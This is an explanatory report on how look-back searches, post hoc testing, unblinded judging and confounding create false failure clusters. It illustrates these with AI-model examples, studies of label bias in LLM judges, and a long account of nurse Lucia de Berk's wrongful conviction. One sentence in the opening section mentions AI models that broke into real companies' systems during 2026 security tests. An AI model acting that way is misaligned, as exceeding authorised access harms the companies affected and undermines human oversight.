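# Clusters made by selection: how AI failures come to be attributed to one model or team

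## How searching around one suspect produces a cluster

When a failure puts a person, AI model, company or team under suspicion, investigators usually search old records for other failures linked to the suspect, and they often find many. This cluster then becomes the main reason for believing that the suspect caused the failures. But a search aimed at one suspect will find more failures near that suspect than elsewhere, even if failures are equally common everywhere. The cluster alone therefore doesn't show how much of it comes from the suspect and how much from the search. Even if the search could have produced the cluster, the suspect may still have caused some of the failures.

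The best-studied cases come from hospitals. One is that of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, who was sentenced to life in prison in 2003 and acquitted in 2010. AI developers now face the same question of whether a cluster implicates the suspect, for instance with the models that broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), written for the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), sets out the statistical pitfalls of the hospital cases. The RSS is concerned both about how the counts in such evidence are analysed and about whether they were compiled without bias.

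In this report, the suspect is the person, AI model, company or team to which people attribute a group of failures. An incident is an event that somebody counts as a failure or harm, whether or not they state their definition. The trigger case is the first incident, which drew attention to the suspect. A look-back review is a search of old records, after a trigger case, for further incidents.

### Incidents, exposure and the two-by-two table

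Investigators usually summarise a cluster in a two-by-two table. The rows separate the suspect from everyone else, and the columns separate occasions with an incident from occasions without one. Each row total is the exposure, or amount of opportunity for an incident, measured in units such as shifts worked, miles driven, users or test runs. Incidents divided by exposure give the incident rate, and the suspect's rate divided by everyone else's gives the rate ratio.

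Suppose ten equally reliable AI models each carry out 1,000 tasks and fail on 20 of them. Ordinary reporting finds only 10% of failures, or 2 per model. Then one of model A's failures attracts attention, and a review of its past tasks finds 90% of its failures, or 18. Nobody reviews the other nine models.

| | Known failure | No known failure | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |
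| Other nine models | 18 | 8,982 | 9,000 |
| Total | 36 | 9,964 | 10,000 |

Model A did a tenth of the work but accounts for half of the known failures. Its apparent incident rate is 1.8%, compared with 0.2% for the others, so it seems to fail nine times as often even though all the models are equally good.

Experts often add a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if the suspect made no difference. For a nurse, according to *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*, "no difference" meant having the same probability of an incident during a shift as any other nurse. For model A it means that each of the 36 known failures had one chance in ten of falling on A. The probability that 18 or more of them did so is then

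P = Σ C(36, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(36−k), summed from k = 18 to k = 36,

where C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures out of 36. The sum comes to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 660 million. The arithmetic is correct. Chance did not put half of the known failures on model A. The review did, and the calculation has no term for the review.

The size of the distortion follows from a short formula:

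apparent rate ratio = true rate ratio × (share of the suspect's incidents found ÷ share of others' incidents found)

Epidemiologists would derive the formula from sensitivity, the share of real cases that a method detects, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* gives the expected observed risk as R × Se + (1 − R) × (1 − Sp), where R is the true risk, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. If nobody mistakes a success for a failure, Sp is 1 and the observed risk is R × Se. Dividing the suspect's observed risk by everyone else's gives the formula. If the search is equally sensitive on both sides, the sensitivities cancel and the ratio is correct, even if the search misses many failures. Here the sensitivities are 0.9 for the suspect and 0.1 for everyone else, so a true ratio of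 1 is observed as 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 9.

Searching harder multiplies a real difference by the same factor. Had model A failed 40 times, twice as often as the others, the review would have found 36 failures and the apparent ratio would have been 18. Someone who sees only the apparent ratio, whether 9 or 18, cannot tell whether model A failed more often or was only searched harder. Green and colleagues make a similar point about nurses, that a cluster of deaths does not prove a crime but can weigh heavily alongside other evidence.

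Model A's cluster arose through differential ascertainment (finding a larger share of the suspect's incidents than of everyone else's). A false or inflated cluster can also come from post hoc testing (testing a suspicion on the same data that raised it), unblinded classification (deciding whether an event counts as an incident while knowing whether the suspect was involved), or confounding (a third factor, such as time of day or task difficulty, being associated with both the suspect's presence and the incidents). All four can occur in one investigation. Investigators can correct for post hoc testing by calculation if they account for the number of possible suspects, and for confounding if the third factor was recorded. Differential ascertainment and unblinded classification distort the incident counts, so correcting them usually requires new data.

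### Differential ascertainment

Medical data show how the number of recorded cases can rise when doctors search harder. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of clot prevention in patients with head injuries, compared groups of patients by how closely doctors had looked for clots. Doctors recorded clots in 5.5% of patients when they tested only for a clinical reason, 15.1% when they did one routine ultrasound scan on the seventh day, and 20.7% when they scanned twice a week. Each of the two higher figures comes from a single group of patients, and the groups may have differed in other ways, so the nearly fourfold gap is only a rough measure of what searching adds.

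Thyroid screening after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident shows how hard it is to interpret such an excess when there is already a suspect, in this case radiation. The prefecture offered ultrasound scans to everyone who had been 18 or younger at the time of the accident. The first round led to 116 cancer diagnoses, and the prevalence was more than 30 times what cancer registries from before the screening would have predicted, according to *Young people's perspectives of thyroid cancer screening and its harms*. The United Nations committee on radiation effects attributed the excess to potential overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, and not to radiation. *Area Dose–Response and Radiation Origin of Childhood Thyroid Cancer in Fukushima* (2023) disputes this, citing a relation between thyroid dose and cancer across areas of the prefecture. The disagreement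 continues, but comparing areas is at least the right kind of test, because all the children compared were screened, which makes the intensity of the search much closer to equal than in a comparison with the old registries.

*Quantifying and Addressing Bias Associated With Imperfect Observation Processes in Epidemiological Studies* describes the general danger that anything associated with better detection can be mistaken for a risk factor. Being under suspicion is associated with better detection almost by definition.

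If investigators knew both shares in the formula, they could divide out the distortion, but they rarely do because they don't know how many incidents remain unfound. They can instead search a sample of the other models' tasks as thoroughly as they searched model A's. A random 1,000 of the other nine models' tasks would contain about 20 failures. The same review would find about 18 of them, and model A's ratio would fall to 1. Just waiting for more incidents does not help. If monitors watch A closely over the next 1,000 tasks and leave the other models to ordinary reporting, they can expect 18 failures against 2 again, which will look like confirmation.

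The problem is worse when nobody knows the exposure. Drug-safety databases, for example, collect reports of side effects but not the number of people who took each drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual substitute, a two-by-two table built from reports alone. One common measure compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a given side effect with the share for all other drugs. If fainting makes up 30 of 100 reports about one drug and 90 of 900 reports about the rest, the ratio is 3. A high ratio is a reason for doctors to read the individual reports, but it cannot give an incident rate, and Cutroneo and colleagues object to using it to rank drugs by risk.

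Publicity directly affects such a ratio. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a November 2026 study of antidepressants in children and adolescents, describes "notoriety bias", in which attention from the media or regulators prompts more reports of an effect that people already connect with a drug, even if the effect has not become more common.

### Post hoc testing

A cluster can appear even when everybody searches equally. Return to the ten models before the look-back review, with 2 reported failures expected for each, and let the actual counts vary by chance around that average. (The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events.) A model that somebody named in advance reaches 6 or more reports about 1 time in 60. But if people wait to see which model stands out and only then name it, what matters is the probability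 that at least one of the ten gets that far:

1 − (1 − 1/60)^10, or about 1 in 6.5.

This is the "Texas sharpshooter" fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes and claims to be a marksman. As the number of places where a cluster could appear grows, the chance of finding one somewhere quickly pulls ahead of the chance of finding one in a particular place. Green and colleagues scatter 1,000 events at random over a year. A particular calendar day has less than a 1% chance of getting 8 or more of them, but the chance that at least one day will is over 93%. They add that among the world's millions of health workers, a one-in-ten-million coincidence will probably happen to somebody.

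A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of possible suspects. That number is hard to choose. There are ten models here, but if a run of failures in any of twelve months, or of any of five kinds, would have seemed just as striking, a cluster could have turned up in 600 places. Even with a cautiously chosen number, the correction does little about unequal searching. Multiplying by ten, for example, only changes model A's 1 in 660 million to 1 in 66 million. The alternative is to set aside the data that raised the suspicion and count failures in new data, provided the new count treats every model alike.

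These calculations also assume that all innocent parties have the same incident rate. In practice, rates vary between people or systems even without any wrongdoing or defect, which is called heterogeneity. If five of the ten models average 1 reported failure each and the other five average 3, the overall average is still 2, but the chance that at least one model reaches 6 rises from about 15% to about 36%. Statistical models can allow for such variation, but only if the analyst has some idea of how large it normally is.

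Even a properly corrected p-value is not the probability that the cluster is a coincidence. Green and colleagues give the example of a test for a disease that 1 person in 1,000 has. The test detects 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not. Among a million people, it flags 900 who are ill and 9,990 who are well, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 in 12 chance of being ill. Murder by a nurse is far rarer than that disease. A serious defect in an AI model may be much more common, and the same p-value would then justify more suspicion.

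### Unblinded classification

Someone has to decide which events count, and knowing when the suspect was present can bias that decision without any dishonesty. In another example from Green and colleagues, deaths on a ward double from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to a nurse who has just joined. Experts who judged every death by the same standard would call 10% of them suspicious, 10 before the nurse's arrival and 20 after, for a ratio of 2. If knowing that the nurse was present raises the experts' rate to 15%, and knowing that the nurse was absent lowers it to 5%, they count 5 suspicious deaths before and 30 after, for a ratio of 6.

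Such knowledge does influence experts. Green and colleagues cite an experiment by Itiel Dror's team, in which forensic pathologists evaluated autopsy findings in a hypothetical child death. They chose homicide over accident more often when told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than when told that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Some commentators defended the pathologists, arguing that information about the carer is legitimate evidence. Green and colleagues reply that the court will weigh that information too, so if an expert has already used it to reach a medical finding, the court will count it twice.

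In AI testing, the classifier is often an "LLM judge", a large language model that grades text. Several experiments have varied only the author's name shown to the judge. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude grade one another's blog posts under true and false labels. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the post. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found instead that most judges gave higher scores to text labelled with their own name and lower scores to the rest.

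Newer models show smaller and less regular effects. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, submitted four self-written texts to Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, 152 times under each of six filenames, for a total of 10,944 scores. The filename typically changed the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, though for one text it moved Sonnet's average by as much as 0.85. The direction also varied by text. Sonnet gave one document 0.75 points more under its own family's name than under a rival's, and another 0.56 points less, so an analyst cannot correct for the label by subtracting a fixed amount. These experiments measured marks for writing, not decisions about whether a failure had occurred, and shifts of this size would matter mainly for borderline events.

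False positives can outweigh missed cases when failures are rare. If the reviewers of model A also counted 1 in 100 of its 980 successful tasks as failures, they would add about 10 incidents to the 18 real ones. The apparent ratio would rise from 9 to 14.

Green and colleagues recommend blinding. A lead investigator who knows the whole case tells each specialist only what that specialist needs, so that a pathologist records a cause of death before learning whether the suspect had access to the patient. Forensic pathologists in the United States have resisted similar proposals, arguing that nobody else is competent to say which parts of the context are medically relevant. The procedure is easier with AI logs. Somebody removes the models' names, mixes A's logs with those of the other nine, and gives them to reviewers who do not know which model is under suspicion. Existing logs can be used,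 but the reviewers must judge them afresh. Removing the names may not fully hide which model wrote a log, since earlier research that Popov cites found that language models can recognise their own writing.

### Confounding

*Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) treats the selection of incidents and confounding as distinct problems, and they need different corrections. Confounding can mislead even when investigators have found every incident and classified each one blind. Green and colleagues describe a hospital where most deaths occurred in the morning, when most nurses were also on duty, so most full-time nurses there saw more deaths during their working hours than occurred in their absence. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2022), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, add that official times of death often fall at the handover between shifts,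 so a conscientious nurse who arrives early and leaves late seems to be present at more deaths than others.

Task difficulty often affects AI failure counts in the same way as the morning shift. Suppose all ten models fail on 5% of hard tasks and 1% of easy ones. Nine of them get 250 hard tasks and 750 easy ones, and each fails 20 times on average. Model A gets 750 hard tasks and 250 easy ones, so it fails 40 times on average, twice as often as the others, although it is just as reliable on each kind of task.

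This problem can be reduced by comparing tools on the same type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from five AI coding tools. Project maintainers accepted 82.1% of changes to documentation but only 66.1% of new features, and the tools did these jobs in different proportions. Overall, maintainers accepted 77.9% of changes from OpenAI's Codex and 61.6% of those from Cognition's Devin, but for changes to tests they accepted 59.6% of Codex's and 64.7% of Devin's. Pinna and colleagues made 64 comparisons within task types and divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 64 to guard against post hoc testing. Only six of the differences were significant at that stricter threshold.

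One of those six was a gap on bug fixes, where maintainers accepted 83.0% of Codex's changes and 45.6% of Devin's. Accounting for task type therefore removed only part of the case against Devin. The remaining differences may not be due to Devin alone, because the comparison did not account for differences between the projects in which the tools worked.

Such a correction can account only for factors that somebody thought to record. Green and colleagues describe a neonatal ward in England where a rise in deaths had led people to suspect the staff. A medical statistician worked out the date the rise began, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the ward's milk formula began coming from a different supplier.

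## Lucia de Berk: how the incidents were collected

Lucia de Berk joined the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague in September 1999 and worked almost entirely on one ward, Medium Care Unit 1 (MCU-1). Early on 4 September 2001, during her night shift, a six-month-old girl named Amber died there unexpectedly. Amber had several genetic disorders, and the hospital first recorded her death as natural. By that afternoon it had reclassified the death as unnatural and called the police. The hospital suspended de Berk within a week, and the police arrested her on 13 December.

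The district court in The Hague sentenced Lucia de Berk to life imprisonment on 24 March 2003 for four murders and three attempted murders, according to the official review panel's report, *Rapport van het driemanschap in de zaak tegen mevrouw de B* (Grimbergen, Groenhuijsen and Vogelzang, 2007). On 18 June 2004 the appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders, and added compulsory psychiatric treatment to the life sentence. The Supreme Court overturned the combined sentence in 2006, but an Amsterdam court imposed life imprisonment again. The Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and in 2010 judges acquitted her of all the murders.

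Many of the details come from people who campaigned for a retrial, chiefly the statistician Richard Gill, the doctor Metta de Noo and her brother Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science. The official panel was separate from the campaign. It was not allowed to decide on guilt or criticise the judges, but it studied the case file and interviewed police officers, prosecutors and the prosecution's statistician. It confirmed many, but not all, of the faults the campaigners had found.

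### From one death to a list

On the morning of Amber's death, a nurse told her superior that de Berk had been present at nine resuscitations in two years. *The Fabrication of Facts* (Derksen, 2007) reports that a list of nine was already going round the wards that day. The head of intensive care repeated the number to the police, but added that it came from a colleague and might be wrong. Before 4 p.m., a paediatrician had told the police of five other deaths like Amber's. The staff who would supply the material for the look-back review therefore knew from the start that it concerned de Berk.

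The police settled on a suspect just as quickly. Two nurses had looked after Amber that night, and the police tapped both their phones from 7 September. In their records, the police called de Berk a "suspect" and her colleague a "witness". The panel found that the police did not yet have sufficient grounds for this distinction, which came largely from talk among the staff.

The hospital's director meanwhile ordered an internal inquiry to separate facts from rumours. On 17 September he gave the police the result, a list of five deaths and five successful resuscitations that staff had misgivings about. De Berk had been present at all ten. Every event came from MCU-1 and from the two years she had worked there. The doctors who drew up the list said they had judged each event before checking who was on duty. Derksen doubts this, because they worked on the ward where the list of nine had been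 circulating.

The hospital also consulted a retired professor of paediatrics. He later testified that the hospital first asked him whether it was more than a coincidence that five children had died and four had needed resuscitation. According to the director, the professor thought each death was understandable by itself, but that all of them together could not be right.

The hospital had a complete register of deaths, but apparently none of successful resuscitations. One of the paediatricians told the prosecutor that the team had to rely on people's memories for those, and on printed discharge letters, which normally mentioned serious incidents. The director told the police that nurses had listed, from memory, resuscitations on the ward in which de Berk was involved. A list made this way leaves out resuscitations on other people's shifts, however many there were.

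The head of intensive care had a log, which showed nine resuscitations on MCU-1 since November 1999. She thought the count was off by one or two at most. Nobody had started the log with de Berk in mind, which made it better evidence than the nurses' recollections. But it was meant to record how long nurses were away from their own wards helping with resuscitations, and it seems to have covered only those for which staff called the resuscitation team.

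### What counted as an incident

The police asked Henk Elffers, a professor of the psychology of law who had trained as a statistician, whether de Berk's presence at so many incidents could be due to chance. In *Distribution of incidents of resuscitation and death in the Juliana Kinderziekenhuis*, Elffers (2002) defined an incident as a situation in which a patient needed resuscitation, whether or not it succeeded. He did not define resuscitation, a shift or the time of an incident, and the panel concluded that nobody could reproduce his calculation without those definitions.

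The data did not fit even the definition he gave. One of the nine incidents from the children's hospital was a boy's suspected overdose of the sedative chloral hydrate, which involved no resuscitation. The incidents the police supplied from the Red Cross Hospital, where de Berk had worked in 1997, were all deaths. The panel looked at six of these and found no record of a resuscitation attempt in five. Doctors had decided in advance not to resuscitate some of the patients.

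Elffers told the panel that he had asked for every resuscitation on the unit, with its date and time. He received nine, and the panel could not find out why he was given those. They appeared to be the events in the director's complaint that took place after 1 October 2000. If so, they could not have included any incident from another nurse's shift, because the director had listed only events at which de Berk was present.

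Loose definitions also left room for unblinded classification, and Derksen found two pairs of similar events that the hospital had treated differently. One boy needed resuscitation in both October and December 2000. His heart did not stop or need massage either time. De Berk was on shift only for the December event, which the hospital's doctors called suspicious. They called the October event natural. In the other pair, two children became comatose after receiving chloral hydrate, and the doctors treated only the case on de Berk's shift as suspicious. That comparison is weaker, because nobody had measured the level of the drug in the other child. Two pairs that a critic picked out cannot show how often this happened, but the October resuscitation should have been in the count and was not.

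People reclassified other events when they learned more about where de Berk had been. A surgeon at the Red Cross Hospital had attributed a patient's death in 1997 to natural causes, but in 2001, after reading about the investigation in the press, he decided that it had been unnatural. The district court had convicted de Berk of murder for another death, but during the appeal it emerged that she had been off sick for three days at the time, and the death was again classified as natural.

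Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong write in *Elementary Statistics on Trial* (2018) that investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, and Derksen agrees. The panel found no sign that the police had discarded incidents at the children's hospital, except by deciding to investigate only her ward and her period of employment. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as discarding. The police looked briefly at three deaths elsewhere in the hospital, found nothing to connect de Berk with them and went no further. That can be a sensible way to investigate a suspect, but it doesn't produce a usable count of incidents for everyone else. In any case, most of the selection had taken place inside the hospital before the police received the list.

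Some omissions favored de Berk. Elffers's count left out two further events on her shifts, both involving the same boy. The police knew of these events but were unsure whether they were incidents or just part of his illness.

The police made a chart of which staff had been present at or involved in eleven of the incidents. De Berk had been there every time, but another nurse had some connection with seven of the eleven. Of the seven incidents at the children's hospital that the appeal court later held to be crimes, another nurse had been present at four, including both supposed poisonings. The panel stressed that it suspected nobody else, and the police pointed out that the chart did not show what each person had done. Still, being around for many of the incidents was evidently less unusual than it sounded when people mentioned only de Berk.

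### The search in other hospitals

As their suspicion grew, the police turned to three other hospitals in The Hague where de Berk had worked. According to the panel, they asked the Red Cross and Leyenburg hospitals for records of sudden, unexpected deaths on her wards during the periods when she worked there, whether or not she was present. But a member of Leyenburg's board testified that the police had asked about patients who died or needed resuscitation during her shifts or just afterwards.

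The Red Cross Hospital reconsidered old deaths on de Berk's shifts and reported seven as suspicious. Two cases at Leyenburg led to charges and twelve more raised doubts, and the Penitentiary Hospital added one death. The police investigated about thirty cases in all, and the prosecution charged her with thirteen murders and four attempted murders.

The panel considered this search defensible. If the police have good reason to think that someone committed murder in one hospital, it makes sense to check the others. But it is a mistake to treat the extra cases as independent confirmation. Nobody reviewed old deaths in the same way for any other nurse, so differential ascertainment could have produced a new cluster in each hospital.

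### The figures and their correction

Elffers used data from the children's hospital and from two wards of the Red Cross Hospital. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong print the final version as follows:

| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 336 | 339 | 1,704 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
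| Incidents on her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

The 336 is almost certainly a misprint for 366, the number in Elffers's report. His figures for ward 41 covered August to November 1997, which is 122 days of three shifts each. The true total would then be 1,734 shifts, but the 30 extra shifts are too few to matter here.

Some accounts give nine incidents at the children's hospital because Elffers used nine in his reports of 5 February and 8 May 2002. In a third report, on 29 May, he left out a death on 18 April 2001 because the prosecution had not charged de Berk with it. He also removed an uncharged death from ward 42, which reduced her count there from six to five. The panel could not establish who had asked for the change. According to *Lying Statistics Damn Nurse Lucia de B* (Gill, 2007), Elffers later regretted giving way to pressure from the court. He told the panel that it had been an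 illogical step.

The change made the numbers slightly less damaging to de Berk, but it made the comparison meaningless. An incident at the children's hospital now meant an event for which the prosecution had charged her, so the count for other nurses' shifts had to be zero. On ward 42, all nine deaths outside her shifts stayed in the table, although the prosecution had not charged her with those either.

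De Noo's sister-in-law was the chief paediatrician at the children's hospital and had led its internal inquiry. De Noo became uneasy about the conviction, and she and Derksen went back to the medical records. They found three incidents outside de Berk's shifts that the count had missed, two of them at the children's hospital, and five more for which they could not tell whose shift it had been. They also found that two of the incidents attributed to de Berk at the children's hospital had happened in the shift after hers.

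In *Learning from Lucia*, Gill applied these corrections to the original nine incidents. Derksen started from the seven the court found proven, and so got a lower figure for de Berk.

| Children's hospital | Incidents in her 142 shifts | Incidents in the other 887 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Elffers, 8 May 2002 | 9 | 0 |
| Elffers, 29 May 2002 | 8 | 0 |
| Gill's correction | 7 | 4 |
| Derksen's correction | 5 | 4 |

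Gill's version is better. Derksen removed events from de Berk's side because the court had not convicted her of them, which repeats the mistake of 29 May. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong say removing them makes no statistical sense, even though it helps her.

Gill's corrected table still shows a large excess. De Berk had an incident in 4.9% of her shifts, compared with 0.45% of other shifts, a rate ratio of about 11. Part of the excess may come from incidents that are still missing, as Gill knew of at least two more outside her shifts that nobody had listed because they had not seemed suspicious. Three children also accounted for seven of the eleven incidents, so the incidents were not independent.

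For ward 42 of the Red Cross Hospital, Elffers's original table counted deaths both in de Berk's shifts and in the others. After one correction to the timing, patients died in 5 of de Berk's 58 shifts and in 10 of the other 281, a ratio of about 2.4. This excess was much smaller than the one found where the count depended on people's memory of resuscitations.

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong also tested how much a few forgotten incidents would matter. They kept de Berk's eight incidents at the children's hospital and added imaginary ones to the 887 shifts she did not work. Each time, they calculated the probability that at least eight incidents would fall on her shifts if incidents were spread randomly over all the shifts.

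| Incidents added outside her shifts | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9,043,864 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,137,586 |
| 2 | 1 in 257,538 |
| 3 | 1 in 79,497 |
| 4 | 1 in 29,989 |
| 5 | 1 in 13,051 |
| 6 | 1 in 6,329 |
| 7 | 1 in 3,341 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,889 |

One forgotten incident makes the coincidence eight times more probable, and eight make it almost 4,800 times more probable. Eight omissions would mean that staff forgot an incident in fewer than 1% of the other shifts. An error of that size is easy to believe, given how the hospital compiled its list. The same calculation on Gill's corrected table gives a probability of about 1 in 5,900, which is still small but far larger than the 1 in 342 million that Elffers eventually reported for the three wards together.

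### The ward's earlier years

All of these tables show how incidents were divided between de Berk and her colleagues, but not whether the ward had an unusual number of them. In September 2002 the prosecutor told the district court that only five patients had died on MCU-1 since 1996, that de Berk had been involved every time, and that this could not be chance.

The statement was literally true only because the ward had been called Internal 1 until November 1999. The panel found that eight children had died there between January 1996 and the change of name, all before de Berk arrived. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong write that the hospital's director had kept this from the investigators, but according to the panel, the director had given the police a list of deaths on every ward since 1996, and it was in the case file. The prosecutor told the panel that he had not known the figures and regretted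 what he had said.

Derksen compares seven deaths in 1996–1998 with six in 1999–2001 and concludes that deaths fell while a serial killer was supposedly at work. Using calendar years makes this comparison too favourable to de Berk, because she was there for only two of the last three years and one of the six children died before she started. There were eight deaths in the 44 months before she arrived, about 2.2 a year, and five in her 24 months, or 2.5 a year, which is no real difference with numbers this small.

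The totals also cannot rule out murder. The panel suggested that the hospital may have begun sending more dying children home, in which case deaths on the ward should have fallen. All five deaths in de Berk's time there also came in her last eleven months. But Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong report that an earlier year had even more incidents, so the ward could have a bad year without a murderer.

When the inquiry began, there was no independent evidence that anyone had committed a crime. The hospital had recorded the deaths as natural, no witness ever saw de Berk harm a patient, and the suspicion of murder arose from the apparent run of incidents. Elffers also believed from the start that there had been far more incidents than normal. His method could not have shown this belief to be wrong, because it took the number of incidents as given and measured only how they were divided between de Berk's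 shifts and other shifts. The panel concluded that the police should also have examined the ward's earlier deaths and resuscitations for suspicious cases.

### How the appeal court kept the coincidence

By the time of the appeal, other academics had attacked Elffers's calculation, and the judges dropped it. They wrote that "a statistical calculation of probability plays no part at all" in their verdict, which they said rested on medical evidence. They used a chain argument instead, first holding that de Berk had poisoned Amber with digoxin, a heart drug, and had given a boy an overdose of chloral hydrate. The prosecution called these two cases the locomotives that would pull the other cases along like wagons.

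For the other cases the court had neither a poison nor a witness. According to Gill, it reasoned that the incidents at the children's hospital had come within a short time on a ward where little usually happened, that de Berk had been present at each one, that doctors had excluded a natural cause, and that she could not explain why she was always there. The judges found "no plausible explanation" for her involvement in so many deaths and life-threatening incidents. Once they had accepted one or two crimes as proved, they treated the improbability of the rest as enough to convict her of those as well.

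This form of argument is not unreasonable, because good evidence that a nurse has poisoned one patient makes murder a more likely explanation for other unexplained deaths. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado fault the evidence, not the logic. The supporting facts were collected in the same flawed way. The ward seemed quiet because nobody had told the judges about its earlier deaths, and de Berk's presence at every incident reflected how the hospital had drawn up its list.

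The medical opinions also depended partly on the coincidence. According to Gill, in every case most of the experts considered the death natural, but at least one did not. The retired professor who had advised the hospital told the police that he doubted the deaths were natural partly because it was statistically so unlikely that one nurse would always be involved. When the court relied on his opinion as medical evidence, it counted the coincidence twice, the error that Green and colleagues warn about with pathologists.

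### The reopening

Derksen published a book about the case in 2006 and asked the Dutch committee for closed criminal cases to look into it, which led to the panel's inquiry. A better count of the incidents was unlikely to be enough for a retrial, because the Supreme Court required a new fact and did not then accept a new scientific interpretation of existing evidence as one. The campaigners therefore had to refute the first link in the chain of proof, the claim that Amber had been poisoned.

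The panel consulted Gideon Koren, a toxicologist in Toronto. Doctors had been treating Amber with digoxin, and Koren thought her blood level before death had probably been 1 to 3 nanograms per millilitre, consistent with normal treatment. He called it "quite shocking" that anyone had taken the measurement after death as proof of poisoning. In October 2007 the panel advised the prosecution service to seek a retrial, mainly for this reason.

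The Supreme Court's advocate-general, who advises its judges, did not regard the panel's report as a new fact but commissioned another medical investigation. It found that Amber could well have died naturally, of exhaustion. An important expert from the original trial agreed, and said he had been given incomplete information. The Supreme Court accepted this as the new fact it needed for a retrial. De Berk was already out of prison when the retrial began. When the judges acquitted her in 2010, they praised the nurses for their efforts to save the patients.

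## Lucia de Berk: what the probability calculations assumed

The incident counts in Lucia de Berk's case were unreliable. Elffers's final table listed 27 incidents on three wards, 14 of them on de Berk's shifts, but his figure of 1 in 342 million would have been wrong even if those counts had been correct.

### Elffers's calculation

In his first report, Elffers took the number of incidents on each ward as given and calculated how they would fall across the shifts by chance. He had considered comparing de Berk's wards with similar wards in other hospitals, but decided against it because hospitals differ in their patients and quality of care, and because deaths on medium-care children's wards are too rare for a useful comparison.

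The probability calculations assumed that every shift on a ward carries the same risk of an incident, day or night, whichever nurse is on duty. They also assumed that incidents are independent, so that one incident does not make another more or less likely.

Suppose a ward has N shifts, I of them with an incident, and a nurse works S of the shifts. The probability that exactly L of the incidents happen on that nurse's shifts is then

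P(L) = C(S, L) × C(N − S, I − L) ÷ C(N, I),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed L and every higher number.

At the children's hospital, de Berk worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts, and all 8 incidents happened on them. The chance of the first incident falling on one of her shifts was 142 in 1,029. For the second, it was 141 in the remaining 1,028, and so on down to 135 in 1,022 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives about 1 in 9 million.

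Elffers realised that this was post hoc testing, because the same incidents had raised the suspicion. To allow for it, he asked how likely it was that any of the ward's 27 nurses would have such a record. (Some later accounts give 26.) This made the probability almost exactly 27 times as large, or 1 in 335,000.

He made no such correction for the Red Cross Hospital, because by then he was testing a nurse whom the police had already identified. On ward 42, the probability that at least 5 of the 14 incidents would fall on her 58 shifts was 0.072. On ward 41, Elffers knew of only one shift that she had worked, and a patient had died during it. Incidents had occurred on 5 of that ward's 366 shifts, so he put the probability at 5/366, or 0.014. In his report of 29 May, Elffers (2002), in *Elaborated analysis*, multiplied the three results:

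0.0000029854 × 0.071559 × 0.013661 = 0.0000000029, or 1 in 342 million.

It is reasonable to test a suspicion on a second set of data without a correction only if nobody chose that set for what it contained. Gill points out in *Lying Statistics Damn Nurse Lucia de B* that the calculation left out a neighbouring, almost identical ward where investigators had at first suspected de Berk of murder. Her lawyer also discovered that she had worked three shifts on ward 41, not one. The chance of at least one incident in three shifts is 0.041, and this correction alone would have changed the final result to about 1 in 115 million.

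### Multiplying p-values across wards

Multiplying the eight fractions for the children's hospital was correct because together they gave the probability of one definite event, but multiplying the p-values of three wards was a mistake. If a nurse's presence makes no difference, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of all innocent nurses will get 0.5 or less on any ward. A nurse who gets 0.5 on each of ten wards has an ordinary record, but the product is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. Elffers rejected chance as an explanation below 1 in 1,000, so his method would incriminate this nurse.

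Derksen gives the example of a nurse who keeps changing hospitals and has an unremarkable probability of 1 in 3 at each. By Elffers's threshold, that nurse comes under suspicion at the seventh hospital, while a colleague who had just as many incidents but stayed at one hospital would not. Elffers wrote that including the other incidents de Berk was charged with could only make his result smaller. He meant this as reassurance, but adding any ward could only make the result smaller, however ordinary her record there.

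The product is the probability that a nurse with de Berk's shifts would have at least as many incidents as she did on each ward. This is a strange standard for comparing records, because a nurse present at all 22 incidents at the children's hospital and on ward 42, but at none on ward 41, would not count as having a record as extreme as that of de Berk, who was present at 14 incidents in total.

Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, suggest a correction that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised. It begins with the same multiplication, but then asks how often the product of that many random numbers between 0 and 1 would be so small. For n p-values with product x, the answer is

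combined p-value = x × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(n−1)/(n−1)!), where a = −ln x.

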